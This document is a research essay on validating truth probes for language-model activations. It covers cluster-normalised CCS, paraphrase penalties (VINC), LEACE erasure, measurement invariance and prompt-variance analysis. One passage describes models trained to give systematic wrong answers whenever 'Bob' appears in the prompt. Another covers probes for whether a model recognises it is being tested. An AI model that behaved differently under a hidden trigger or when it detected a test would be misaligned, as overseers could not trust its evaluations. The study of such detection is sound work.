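1. Average the "Yes" and "No" activations of each contrast pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters. (Their clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters itself.)
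3. Within each cluster, centre the "Yes" and "No" activations separately and divide each group by its standard deviation.
4. Fit CCS or another unsupervised probe to the result.

The answer word and correctness change sign between the two halves of a pair, so averaging the halves cancels them but keeps a planted word, which is the same in both. Clustering the averages should therefore group the pairs by planted word. In a cluster where every text contains "Banana", the product of planted word and answer word is the same as the answer word, so centring removes it. How much the method removes depends on how well the clusters match the planted word, and a good match isn't guaranteed.

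Laurito and colleagues repeated two distractor experiments by Farquhar and colleagues with Mistral-7B, using film reviews. The table gives average accuracy in predicting the reviews' sentiment.

| Probe | Random words, plain centring | Random words, clusters | Alice's opinion, plain centring | Alice's opinion, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

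Logistic regression with labels reached an accuracy of 0.94 with the random words and 0.85 with Alice's opinion, so clustering recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy. The test texts had only plain centring, so the improvement came from a better direction, not cleaner test data. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the experiment in which Alice gives wrong answers about companies, as probes on three models did well there with either kind of centring.

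Clustering barely changed the effect of instructions. On a set of tricky true and false claims, CCS scored 0.66 after a plain question and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. With clustering, it scored 0.65 and 0.76. The same correction also left the conclusions of Canavan and colleagues unchanged.

The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but may need further study. I think there is reason to doubt it, because the statement comes before the answer word, so the last activation may still represent whether the statement is true, which is the same in both halves of the pair. If the clusters sorted statements by truth, centring within them would also remove correctness. Clusters that sort by polarity would be harmless, but they wouldn't correct a probe that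 reads the core proposition, because each cluster would still contain both true and false core propositions.

### Penalising differences between paraphrases

A statement keeps its truth value when someone rewords it, so a truth probe should give all its paraphrases similar scores. The research group EleutherAI built this into a method called VINC, for variance, invariance and negative covariance. (With labels it becomes VINC-S, where the S stands for supervision.) It looks for the direction of fixed length that maximises

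α(V⁺ + V⁻) − 2γC − βP + σG.

V⁺ and V⁻ are the variances of the "Yes" and "No" scores across statements, and C is the covariance between them, all computed after averaging over paraphrases. P is the average variance among paraphrases of the same text. G depends on labels and grows with the gap between the mean scores of true and false texts. The researcher chooses the four weights α, β, γ and σ. Setting α = γ and β = σ = 0 gives the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS. The best direction is an eigenvector, as in the later method of Schouten and Bloem.

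The penalty βP discourages features that vary between paraphrases, but the method can still select such a feature if it varies enough between statements. The penalty also does not affect features that the paraphrases share. If every paraphrase of a question contains "Banana", P is no larger for a probe that detects "Banana" than for one that detects truth. The same applies to the core proposition, and to polarity if the paraphrases keep the "not". P does not penalise the answer word either, because the method compares "Yes" texts only with "Yes" texts. EleutherAI therefore erased the answer word and the identity of the paraphrase separately, using the linear method described below.

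To test VINC, EleutherAI used models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" did. It trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, then tested whether they could distinguish true from false answers to harder questions with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, with a uniform template around the paraphrases, VINC's best settings had an AUROC of 0.648. The difference between the means of true and false texts scored 0.63, and the principal-component method scored 0.611.

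EleutherAI later called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" because it gave no evidence that any of the methods would predictably generalise better. Every setting that included the variance term and left out the negative-covariance term scored 0.648, so the paraphrase penalty can't have contributed much. EleutherAI says only that the penalty might be slightly useful. One possible reason for its small effect is that every probe in the comparison already averaged its scores over paraphrases at test time, which cancels some of the effect of wording. The test also put the method at somewhat of a disadvantage, since the models' special training hadn't included prompts with the answer already filled in.

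Researchers can also apply the idea to the model itself. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a text encoder so that paraphrases of a claim have similar representations, while oppositely labeled claims about the same document have different ones. This may produce a good detector, but the detector no longer shows what the original model represents.

### Erasing a labeled nuisance

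LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, removes a nuisance that the researcher has labeled. Let δ be the mean activation of the texts with the nuisance minus the mean of those without it, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. For a yes-no nuisance, the method replaces h with

h − δ × [δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ].

The fraction estimates how far a text lies towards the group with the nuisance, based on the text's activation. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. The average fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two groups, so subtracting δ times the fraction from each activation makes the group means equal. By the theorem on equal means, no linear classifier can then detect the nuisance in these texts. Of all affine maps that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.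 Unlike centring by group, LEACE needs no nuisance labels for new texts.

Earlier methods fitted a classifier for the nuisance, removed the classifier's direction and repeated. This can take many rounds. When *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied such a method to correctness itself in five models, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75 after 32 rounds. LEACE removes a single direction in one step.

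*LEACE* tested the method by erasing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession fell only slightly, from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between men and women in how often it correctly identified a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but also raised the gap to 0.158. The refitted classifier's results are more relevant to truth probes, which are normally fitted after erasure.

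The guarantee weakens on new texts. After He and colleagues erased attributes such as smiling from models' activations on photographs of faces, a linear classifier had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the images used for the erasure and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. The squared error grows with the ratio of activation entries to texts, so a few hundred texts are too few for activations with 4,096 entries. Small neural networks still detected the erased attributes in new images, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90. Nonlinear erasure can do better against such networks. After the erasure in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), three other kinds of classifier predicted gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender. Linear erasure is enough in principle for a linear truth probe, though.

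Erasure may also work only for the kind of text used to fit it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* applied LEACE to truth itself, one kind of truth at a time. AUROC fell to 0.5 for the erased kind, but the effect on other kinds varied, and removing some directions did not harm the other kinds. If negation behaves similarly, an erasure fitted on statements about cities may leave negation readable in statements about science.

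### When erasure takes truth with it

LEACE equalises the average activations of affirmative and negated statements. If one group contains more true statements than the other, part of the difference between those averages reflects truth, and erasure removes that part too. The table shows four sets of 200 statements. The last two columns give the percentage of the variation in statement truth that remains, assuming that the activations represent truth, the core proposition and polarity along separate directions without noise.

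| Set | Affirmative true | Affirmative false | Negated true | Negated false | Left after erasing polarity | Left after erasing core proposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Negated mostly true | 50 | 50 | 90 | 10 | 81 | 96 |
| Falsehoods made with "not" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Affirmative only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each percentage is 1 minus the squared correlation between truth and the erased property, or 100 where the property is constant and there is nothing to erase. Truth is uncorrelated with both properties in the balanced set. It is the same label as polarity in the third set and the same label as the core proposition in the last set, so erasing that property also erases truth.

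In the second set, erasing polarity partly damages the truth signal. Suppose the activation has two entries, t for truth and p for polarity, so that a true negated statement is (1, −1). Erasing polarity sets the second entry to zero and changes the first to t + 0.4p. True statements then have the value 1.4 if affirmative and 0.6 if negated, while false ones have −0.6 and −1.4. Affirmative and negated statements now both average 0.4, as the method requires. But the gap between a true negated statement and a false affirmative one shrinks from 2 to 1.2, so any noise in the activations will cause more mistakes between them.

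He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When truth and the nuisance are associated, a linear score that separates true from false statements can have equal averages in the two nuisance groups only if it scores those groups differently among statements with the same truth value. On their X-rays, LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73 per cent of the loss came from comparisons between an image with a tube and an image without one.

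Their remedy is to compute the difference between nuisance groups separately within each class of the task and erase both differences. For the X-rays, this means comparing images with and without a tube separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among the rest. The probe's AUROC recovered to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a logistic regression detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.624, compared with 0.606 after ordinary LEACE and 0.822 before any erasure. On the photographs of faces, the remedy helped only where the two attributes were strongly associated.

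Applied to truth probes, this version removes both the direction v that detects negation and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P. Among true statements, affirmative minus negated is 2(v + t_P), because the core proposition changes along with the polarity. Among false statements, it is 2(v − t_P). Erasing both differences therefore removes the plane that v and t_P span and leaves whatever part of t_G lies outside it. In the second set of the table, this erasure would leave truth intact. The method requires truth labels and enough statements in all four cells. With 10 false negated statements, the estimate for false statements would be very poor. He and colleagues had about 100 images in their rarest cell and activations with 768 entries, and they attribute the slightly weaker protection to having so few images for that many entries.

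Choosing a different eraser does not solve the problem. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents an eraser that removes a nuisance while keeping the covariance between the activations and the task label. The paper also proves that any two erasers that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if a linear classifier is refitted without a penalty on large weights. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.009 between the two methods for refitted linear classifiers. The choice matters more when whatever reads the activations stays fixed, as a language model's final layer usually does.

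### Why products survive

LEACE leaves products in place for the same reason that centring does. Its formula contains only the difference between two group means, and in a balanced set the product of a planted word and the answer word contributes nothing to that difference. Stronger erasure of the same label wouldn't help, because the product contains no information about the label, linear or otherwise. Similarly, knowing whether two fair coin tosses match tells you nothing about either toss until you know the result of the other.

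Erasing a single direction seems to miss much of how a model represents negation. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased negation from BERT-base and measured how much this reduced the distance between pairs of minimally different sentences. The distance shrank by only 3 to 10 per cent, depending on the layer, though removing random directions had almost no effect. We would expect such a small reduction if much of the effect of "not" depends on the rest of the sentence, as its effect on truth does. On a task that requires negation, erasure at layer 6 lowered accuracy from 59 to 45.7 per cent, but erasure at deeper layers raised it slightly on average.

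A researcher can erase a product of features by giving it its own label. Multiplying the code for "Banana" or "Shed" by the code for "Yes" or "No" gives a new yes-no nuisance label, which LEACE can erase like any other. In a balanced set, this product is uncorrelated with correctness, so erasing it is safe. But the researcher has to think of the product first, and the number of candidates grows quickly with the number of features. For example, ten yes-no features of a question can combine with the answer word in 1,024 ways.

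Erasing all of these products would also erase correctness, which is one of them. If the answer word's own effect were erased too, the two halves of a contrast pair would be identical, and no probe could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one.

### Balance the data or correct them?

Before choosing a correction, a researcher should count the texts for every combination of truth and each known nuisance. If a combination is missing, as in the last two rows of the table, the only solution is to write or collect the missing texts. If every combination exists but some have fewer texts, adding texts to those is still the best choice when the researcher can write them, as is usually possible for short factual statements. Klein found that training on data in which truth and a nuisance were uncorrelated mostly removed the nuisance's systematic effect, whereas erasing the nuisance from correlated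 data only reduced the effect.

Correction makes sense for data that is hard to rewrite, such as records of what a model did in real use. With truth labels and a reasonable number of texts in every cell, the researcher can weight the texts so that each cell counts equally, or erase the nuisance separately among true and false texts. Ordinary LEACE is safe only if the nuisance and truth are nearly uncorrelated, in which case a supervised probe gains little from using the nuisance anyway. Unsupervised probes need centring by template and answer word even on balanced data, because they tend to pick up prominent features whether or not these correlate with truth. If the nuisance is unknown, the researcher can fit the probe with and without clustering and compare the directions. A large change suggests a distractor.

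## Testing whether the probe measures the same thing in every format

Centring and erasure can remove format from the texts a researcher already has, but they are not guaranteed to do so for a new template. Even if a probe ranks true statements above false ones in two templates, a score of 1 may indicate truth in one and falsehood in the other. Psychologists have a standard series of tests for the same problem, which they face when comparing questionnaire scores between countries or age groups.

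*WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, a study of an intelligence test, explains that measurement invariance requires scores to differ between people only if the people differ in the attribute being measured. For example, a questionnaire lacks measurement invariance if equally sociable people in two countries give different answers to "I enjoy parties", because the item then measures something besides sociability.

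### Intercepts and loadings

The tests use the factor model from earlier, with separate numbers for each group of people. For an item in group g,

score = intercept_g + loading_g × trait + error.

The intercept is the score expected at a trait level of zero, and the loading is how much the score rises per unit of the trait. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* distinguishes three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

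| Level | What has to be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and the items that load on each | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Correlations between factors |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Suppose "I enjoy parties" has a loading of 0.8 in two countries but an intercept of 3.0 in the first and 3.4 in the second. Equally sociable people then score 0.4 higher on the item in the second country, so comparing national averages would make that country look more sociable than it is relative to the first. Comparisons within a country are unaffected. If the loading were 0.8 in the first country and 0.4 in the second, the same difference in sociability would produce half as large a difference in scores in the second country.

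Some researchers add a fourth level, strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances. An item can have the same intercept and loading in every group and still be noisier in one of them.

### The usual tests and their critics

Researchers first fit a model with the same structure in every group, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, and then the intercepts too. At each step they check how much worse the model fits. Chi-square, the traditional measure, grows with the sample size, so in a large sample even a trivial difference between groups leads to rejecting equality. *The mediating role of psychological entitlement* therefore uses two other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, may fall by at most 0.01 at each step. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is 0 for a perfect fit, may rise by at most 0.015. The change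 in CFI is the most widely used criterion, according to *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*.

*A Self-Determination Perspective in Healthcare* applied these tests to professional groups in an Italian sample. The CFI was 0.921 for the configural model, 0.918 with equal loadings and 0.909 with equal intercepts. Both drops are within the limit, though the second only just. Making the intercepts equal added 18 constraints. If the intercepts really were equal, this would raise chi-square by about 18 on average, but chi-square rose by 106.5. At least some of the intercepts therefore probably differed, though the differences are tolerable by the CFI cut-off.

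Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, argues that the traditions of factor analysis have led researchers to neglect an earlier step, testing the configural model itself. In the Italian study, the configural model's chi-square was 1,191, while a correct model would give about 440. If the structure is wrong in both groups, equal loadings show only that the same wrong model fits both about equally well.

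Full invariance often fails, so researchers also use two looser standards, partial and approximate invariance. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) lists both among its topics. Under partial invariance, a few items may have different loadings or intercepts in each group, while the others stay equal and serve as anchors. Approximate invariance allows small differences in every loading and intercept.

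Partial invariance depends on choosing the right anchors. Suppose four items all have a loading of 1, and people in country B score on average 0.5 higher than people in country A on three of them and 2 higher on the fourth. People in country B could be 0.5 more sociable, with the fourth item's intercept 1.5 too high, or they could be 2 more sociable, with the other three intercepts 1.5 too low. Both explanations fit the averages equally well, and most researchers would prefer the first only because it requires fewer exceptions.

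### The same levels for a probe

For a probe, the groups can be templates, answer words, polarities or language models, and the trait is truth, coded +1 or −1. Truth labels make the test much easier, because the researcher already knows whether each text is true and needs no anchors. The intercept is the midpoint between the average scores of true and false statements, and the loading is half the difference between those averages.

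The table gives invented average scores for one probe in four templates. The last column assumes that scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1.

| Template | True | False | Intercept | Loading | AUROC without variation | AUROC with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.998 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 |
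| D | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.002 |

Templates A and B have metric but not scalar invariance. If scores don't vary around their averages, the AUROC is 1 for each template and for the two combined, because any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two true averages from the two false ones. But a threshold of 0, which is ideal for A, labels every text in B as true and gets half of them wrong. A researcher who reported only AUROC would miss this problem.

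In template C, the loading is a quarter of its value in template A. A threshold of 0 is still best, but the scores for true and false statements overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. In template D, the loading has the opposite sign, as happens when some probes are moved from affirmative to negated statements.

A configural failure is harder to detect. If a probe tracks whether the statement is true in one template and whether its core proposition is true in another, its intercept and its loading on affirmative statements can still be identical in both. Detecting this requires negated statements in every template and separate coefficients for t, c and p in each.

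The same calculation works for answer words if the trait is the correctness of the completed text. A probe that adds 1 to every "Yes" text and subtracts 1 from every "No" text has different intercepts for the two words but equal loadings. Scores are harder to compare between language models, because each model has its own activation space and needs its own probe. Doubling a probe's weights doubles its intercept and loading without changing how it ranks texts. Researchers therefore can't directly compare an average score of 3 in one model with an average of 2 in another. They first need to divide by the spread of each model's scores, or use a measure such as AUROC, which doesn't depend on the units.

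The number of mistakes that a shared threshold causes is a more useful criterion here than the CFI cut-offs, which describe how well a factor model fits a questionnaire. With a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0, the probe accepts about 2 per cent of false statements in template A and 84 per cent in B. If the intercept in B were 0.5 instead of 3, the figure for B would be only 7 per cent, which might be acceptable even if a large sample showed the difference from A to be statistically significant. Resampling whole facts, with all their versions, gives the margin of error.

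For a linear probe, the intercept and loading follow directly from the average activations. Let m_g be the midpoint between the average activations of true and false statements in template g, and let δ_g be the true average minus the false one. Then

intercept_g = w · (m_g − μ)

loading_g = ½ w · δ_g.

If a template adds the same vector to every activation, it changes only the intercept, and centring by template corrects this. Centring cannot correct a change in the loading, which comes from a change in the true-minus-false difference itself. For a difference-in-means probe fitted in template A, the loading in B relative to the loading in A is

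(length of δ_B ÷ length of δ_A) × cosine of the angle between them.

A difference of the same length at an angle of 60 degrees halves the loading. At 90 degrees the loading is zero, and at larger angles its sign reverses.

### Bare statements and requests for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for bare statements and for statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:", but probes fitted on bare statements still worked on the other template in some cases. AUROC for affirmative and negated city statements dropped sharply only in certain layers. The drop was consistently large for statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. Probes for arithmetic lost only some accuracy.

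Two of these logistic regression probes can be at right angles and still transfer, because their weights depend on noise as well as on the true-minus-false difference δ. Suppose truth shifts two entries of the activation equally in both templates, but the second entry is very noisy in template A and the first is very noisy in template B. The probe fitted in A then uses almost only the first entry, and the probe fitted in B almost only the second. The two probes are nearly at right angles although δ is identical, and each has a loading well above zero in the other template. A low cosine between fitted probes is therefore a reason to measure the loading, but not evidence that it has changed.

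The control with a full stop in both templates ruled out the final punctuation mark as the cause of the difference between the directions. Removing "Answer" had a much larger effect. With only "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the direction was closely aligned with the one for bare statements, so the request for judgement alone is not enough to change the direction. Two further controls kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." Their directions also had low similarity to the one for bare statements in most layers, though not as low as when the template had both the question and "Answer:". The "Answer:" cue seems to account for much of the change, and the request for some of the rest. Every template with the cue also had another sentence before the statement, so the experiments don't completely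 separate the effects of the cue and the request.

Perhaps the activation after "Answer:" represents the reply the model is about to give, while the activation at the end of a bare statement represents something about the statement. The two probes would then measure different things, which is a configural failure. The reply would have to be represented in a fairly general form, because the direction was similar whether the template asked for "TRUE or FALSE" or asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement. This would also explain why requesting a judgement improved transfer between tasks. If the model prepares the same kind of reply for arithmetic and simple facts, a probe for that reply should work on both. At layer 25, probes fitted on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the prompt didn't request a judgement, but reached an average AUROC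 of 0.96 when it did.

An arbitrary reply code, like the one Jayabahu used for the secret bit, would test this explanation. If "K" means correct in half of the prompts and incorrect in the other half, a probe that detects the letter the model is preparing to output will fail, while one that detects truth will still work.

These results don't test scalar invariance. AUROC computed within a template doesn't depend on the intercept, so a single threshold for all templates might fail even in layers where the probes transferred well.

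### Statements in context

Text in front of a statement complicates the test because it can legitimately change whether the statement is true. Schouten and colleagues separated legitimate from illegitimate changes in a probe's score by comparing relevant and irrelevant premises. In one item, the question is whether the shortest period of daylight in New York occurs in December or June. The premise that December is during the winter for New York should affect the probe's score for the answer "December", but a string of random letters should not.

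The researchers divided the effect of an irrelevant premise by the effect of the relevant one, so 0 is ideal and 1 means that both move the score equally. For a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-13B, fitted without premises, the ratio was 1.80 for random letters and 1.45 for unrelated sentences. The same probe still classified 93 per cent of answers correctly when the relevant premises were present, so it ranked answers well even though irrelevant text strongly shifted their individual scores.

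Fitting the probe on texts with premises lowered the ratios to 0.54 and 0.48. Part of the improvement comes from dividing by a larger effect of the relevant premise, which now raised the average probability of a supported answer from 0.50 to 0.90 instead of 0.70. This alone would halve the ratio. The rest of the reduction suggests that the new probe also responds somewhat less to irrelevant text. Schouten and colleagues conclude that probes fitted with and without premises find separate but possibly related directions.

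The ratio uses absolute changes, so it doesn't distinguish a changed intercept from a changed loading. If random letters raise the scores of true and false answers alike, a new threshold would fix the problem. If they move both towards the middle, the probe has become less sensitive to truth. Reporting the average change separately for true and false answers would show which happens.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured the two quantities that determine the relative loading: the angle between truth vectors with and without context, and the ratio of their lengths. Four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters were asked to support or refute statements, with or without a relevant passage. The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle then fell sharply to a minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in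 the smaller ones, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

In the final layer, the length ratio ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, depending on the model and dataset. The formula squares the lengths, so the lengths themselves changed by roughly −8 to +16 per cent. A large loss of loading there would therefore have to come from the angle.

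However, these vectors contain the difference between supporting and refuting a statement as well as the difference between truth and falsehood. For each statement, Adarsh and colleagues subtract the activation for the false response from the activation for the true response. The true response supports a true statement but refutes a false one, and the false response does the opposite, so the sign of the support-refute difference depends on whether the statement is true. Averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements would cancel this difference, but the researchers calculated each angle and ratio before averaging. A context that changed how the model represents "support" but not how it represents truth would therefore still change both the angle and the ratio.

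### Typos, translations and retrained probes

When a probe fails in a new format, the information may be missing from the activations, or it may lie along another direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by training and testing a new probe for each format. They altered true and false statements with typos, extra punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation, and translation into French and Spanish, and used ten models from four families.

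On simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before any alteration. As the altered text became less predictable to the model, AUROC fell for linear probes, small neural networks and the model's own answers. Translation also lowered AUROC, but without making the text noticeably less predictable. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly in a normal test as for the full set, so it was not confined to facts the model didn't know.

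Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to their training data. Their results show that finding a better direction for each format is not always enough. The results are weaker evidence about stored knowledge, because a typo can make a city's name unrecognisable, which prevents the model from using the information it has stored about that city. Machine translation errors can also change whether a statement is true.

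The comparison between models is uncertain too. The slopes that measure the decline suggest that the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least robust. But for one combination of model, dataset and probe type, the slope is −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. An ordinary standardised slope with a single predictor can't be below −1, so the −1.76 must be on another scale, and the two analyses may use different scales.

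Negation did not lower the AUROC of the neural-network probes, which Haller and colleagues interpret as robustness to negation. The design can't establish this, because a probe trained only on negated statements may track the truth of the core proposition with the sign reversed, as in Laubrock's experiment. Testing invariance requires both retraining a probe on the new format, to see whether the activations there predict truth, and applying the existing probe unchanged, to see whether the same feature predicts truth in both formats.

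### Dividing the variance among models, prompts and items

Testing many templates in pairs is unwieldy, and it doesn't show how well the results would generalize to new templates. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others set out in 1972, treats the templates in a study as a sample from all those the researcher might have used. It divides the variance in scores among its sources, such as the language model, the prompt, the test items and their combinations.

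The combinations of model and prompt matter most for comparing models. If one prompt raises every model's AUROC by 0.1, the ranking stays the same. But if model X scores 0.8 with one prompt and 0.6 with another, while model Y scores 0.6 and 0.8, the two prompts rank the models in opposite orders, each by a margin of 0.2. In the theory, this is called a model-by-prompt interaction.

For k prompts and n items, the reliability of a ranking of models is

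V_m / (V_m + V_mp/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(k × n)).

V_m is the variance between models, V_mp and V_mi are the variances of the model-by-prompt and model-by-item interactions, and V_r is the remaining variance. If these are 4, 12, 40 and 80, then one prompt and 100 items give 4/(4 + 12 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.23. Using 1,000 items raises this only to 0.25, because adding items doesn't reduce the model-by-prompt term. Using 12 prompts with the original 100 items raises it to 0.73.

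Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this theory to probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. These probes use the same difference-in-means recipe, although they don't target truth. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use. Pairing each test wording with each ordinary wording gave 36 framings around identical task texts. The direction for each framing is the mean activation under the test wording minus the mean under the ordinary wording.

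Directions from the same framing but different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had a similarity of 0.37. Using the last token's activation instead of the average over the prompt gave similarities of 0.98 and 0.35, so the gap is not just because the framing adds many tokens to the average.

Noël then used the directions to score four Qwen2.5 models on 400 separate items. Each model's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 in any layer. Only 0.8 per cent of the variance in these scores came from differences between the models. A ranking of the models from one framing had a reliability of 0.018, which would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited items. Depending on the framing, the correlation between a model's score and the logarithm of its size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Noël found two published studies that disagreed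 about the sign of this correlation, and both results were within this range.

With four models, such correlations could easily be noise. Noël tested this by splitting the items into halves and found that a framing's slope in one half predicted its slope in the other well, with an estimated reliability of 0.87 for the full set. The slopes were therefore mostly stable properties of a framing applied to these four models. The models may also hardly differ in what the probe measures, in which case no method could rank them reliably. The share due to the model was larger in two other families, at 3.2 per cent for Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent for OLMo-2, but in all three families the interaction between model and framing had a larger share.

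The figures should not carry over directly to truth probes. In Noël's design, the probe is meant to detect the framing itself, so a new framing changes both sides of the contrast. In a balanced set of true and false statements, both sides share the same template, so anything it adds to every activation cancels in the difference. Truth directions should therefore vary less between templates, though the results with "Answer:" show that they can still vary a great deal. The similarity of 0.9995 is also unusually high because identical tasks appeared on both sides. When Noël analysed another researcher's prompts, whose surface form varied, the similarity between halves was 0.931.

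The method and its main warning still apply. If we compare truth probes across models using only one template, we cannot separate differences between the models from differences in how they respond to that template.

### How many templates to use and what to report

Noël estimates that reaching a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard, would take about 9 framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and obtains 10 from the OLMo-2 data. The first estimate depends heavily on how much the models are assumed to differ. Under the formula, even with unlimited items, k must be at least four times V_mp/V_m to reach 0.80. The limit of 0.021 for the Qwen2.5 models implies a ratio of about 47, which would require about 190 framings. Researchers comparing models should run a pilot study with several templates and calculate the ratio, because the number of framings needed varies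 between comparisons.

The usual aim in testing one probe on one model is to estimate how often a template breaks it. If the probe works in all of five templates, up to 45 per cent of similar templates could break it, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten successes out of ten lower the limit to 26 per cent, and thirty out of thirty lower it to about 10 per cent. These limits hold only if the templates are drawn independently from those people will use. Ten paraphrases of "Is this correct?" don't meet that condition, and neither do twelve templates made by combining three instructions with four pairs of answer words. Noël found that treating 36 combined framings as independent raised the estimated reliability from 0.257 to 0.629.

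Ten structurally different templates are a reasonable minimum for a general claim about format. They should include bare statements, questions before and after the statement, an answer cue, more than one pair of answer words, and some irrelevant text at the start. The researcher should fit the probe and choose the layer and threshold on some templates, then test it on the rest. If the probe does poorly on a test template, fitting a second probe on that template shows whether the direction has changed or the information is missing.

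A report should give the following for every template, because an average over templates can hide a reversal:

- the exact wording
- the average scores of true and false statements, from which readers can calculate the intercept and loading
- the spread of the scores
- the AUROC for affirmative and for negated statements
- the error rates at a threshold fixed on the training templates

The report should also include the details of the processing. Noël implemented one published method in 12 ways, all consistent with its description. The implementations differed in details such as which layers to search, which tokens to leave out of the average and how the file encoded line breaks. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in scores, more than any other source, and one change in the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

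## Checking the probe with edits that change only the format

A probe can do well in every template even if its score mixes truth with something else. Let T be 1 for a true item and 0 for a false one, and let N be 1 if a nuisance, such as the word "not", is present and 0 if it isn't. Suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives true items 1 or 1.5 and false items 0 or 0.5. Both probes rank every true item above every false one, so both have an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 makes no mistakes with either. The difference appears only when someone changes N and leaves T alone, which moves the second score by half the distance between true and false but doesn't change the first.

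For short factual statements, a balanced set contains the texts needed to measure this movement. Reviews, biographies and records of a model's behavior don't come in matched versions, so the researcher has to edit each text to create its match. Klein did this in "Decodability Is Not Validity", where the target concepts were sentiment and occupation rather than truth.

### Edits, judges and placebos

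The study has four settings. Each pairs a target that the probe should detect with a nuisance that it should ignore.

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edits judged | Accepted (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Sentiment about service | Sentiment about food | 210 | 41 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation | 1,427 | 58 |
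| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First-person wording | 1,083 | 68 |

Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset. The language model gpt-oss-120b wrote the others. In the biographies, it swapped pronouns, first names and gendered nouns. In the Amazon reviews, it replaced single phrases, so that "doesn't work" became "fails" and "Would recommend" became "I would recommend".

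Two language models then judged each pair of texts, without knowing which one had been edited or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found the target unchanged and the nuisance changed, with no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. For the Amazon reviews, Klein checked the nuisance with a word list, and the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong. One judge was much stricter than the other, so requiring both to approve threw away many good edits, but it does seem to have caught the worst ones. When Klein planted reversed opinions, wrong occupations or garbled text in accepted edits, at most one in ten got past both judges.

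Any edit may move a score slightly just by changing some words. Klein measured this with placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the nuisance. These edits leave the text natural, unlike the meaningless placeholder that Sadiekh and colleagues put in place of "not". The median shift from placebo edits was between 1 and 6 per cent of the gap between the two target classes.

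A fifth setting, toxic comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people, mostly failed at the judging stage. Few swaps changed only the nuisance, because replacing one group's name with another's often changed what the comment claimed about the group.

### Four measures

Write s for a probe's score. The main measures are:

decodability = AUROC of s for T, on texts where T and N are as strongly correlated as in training

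leakage = ½(|A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5|)

conflict = AUROC of s for T, using only texts where T and N differ

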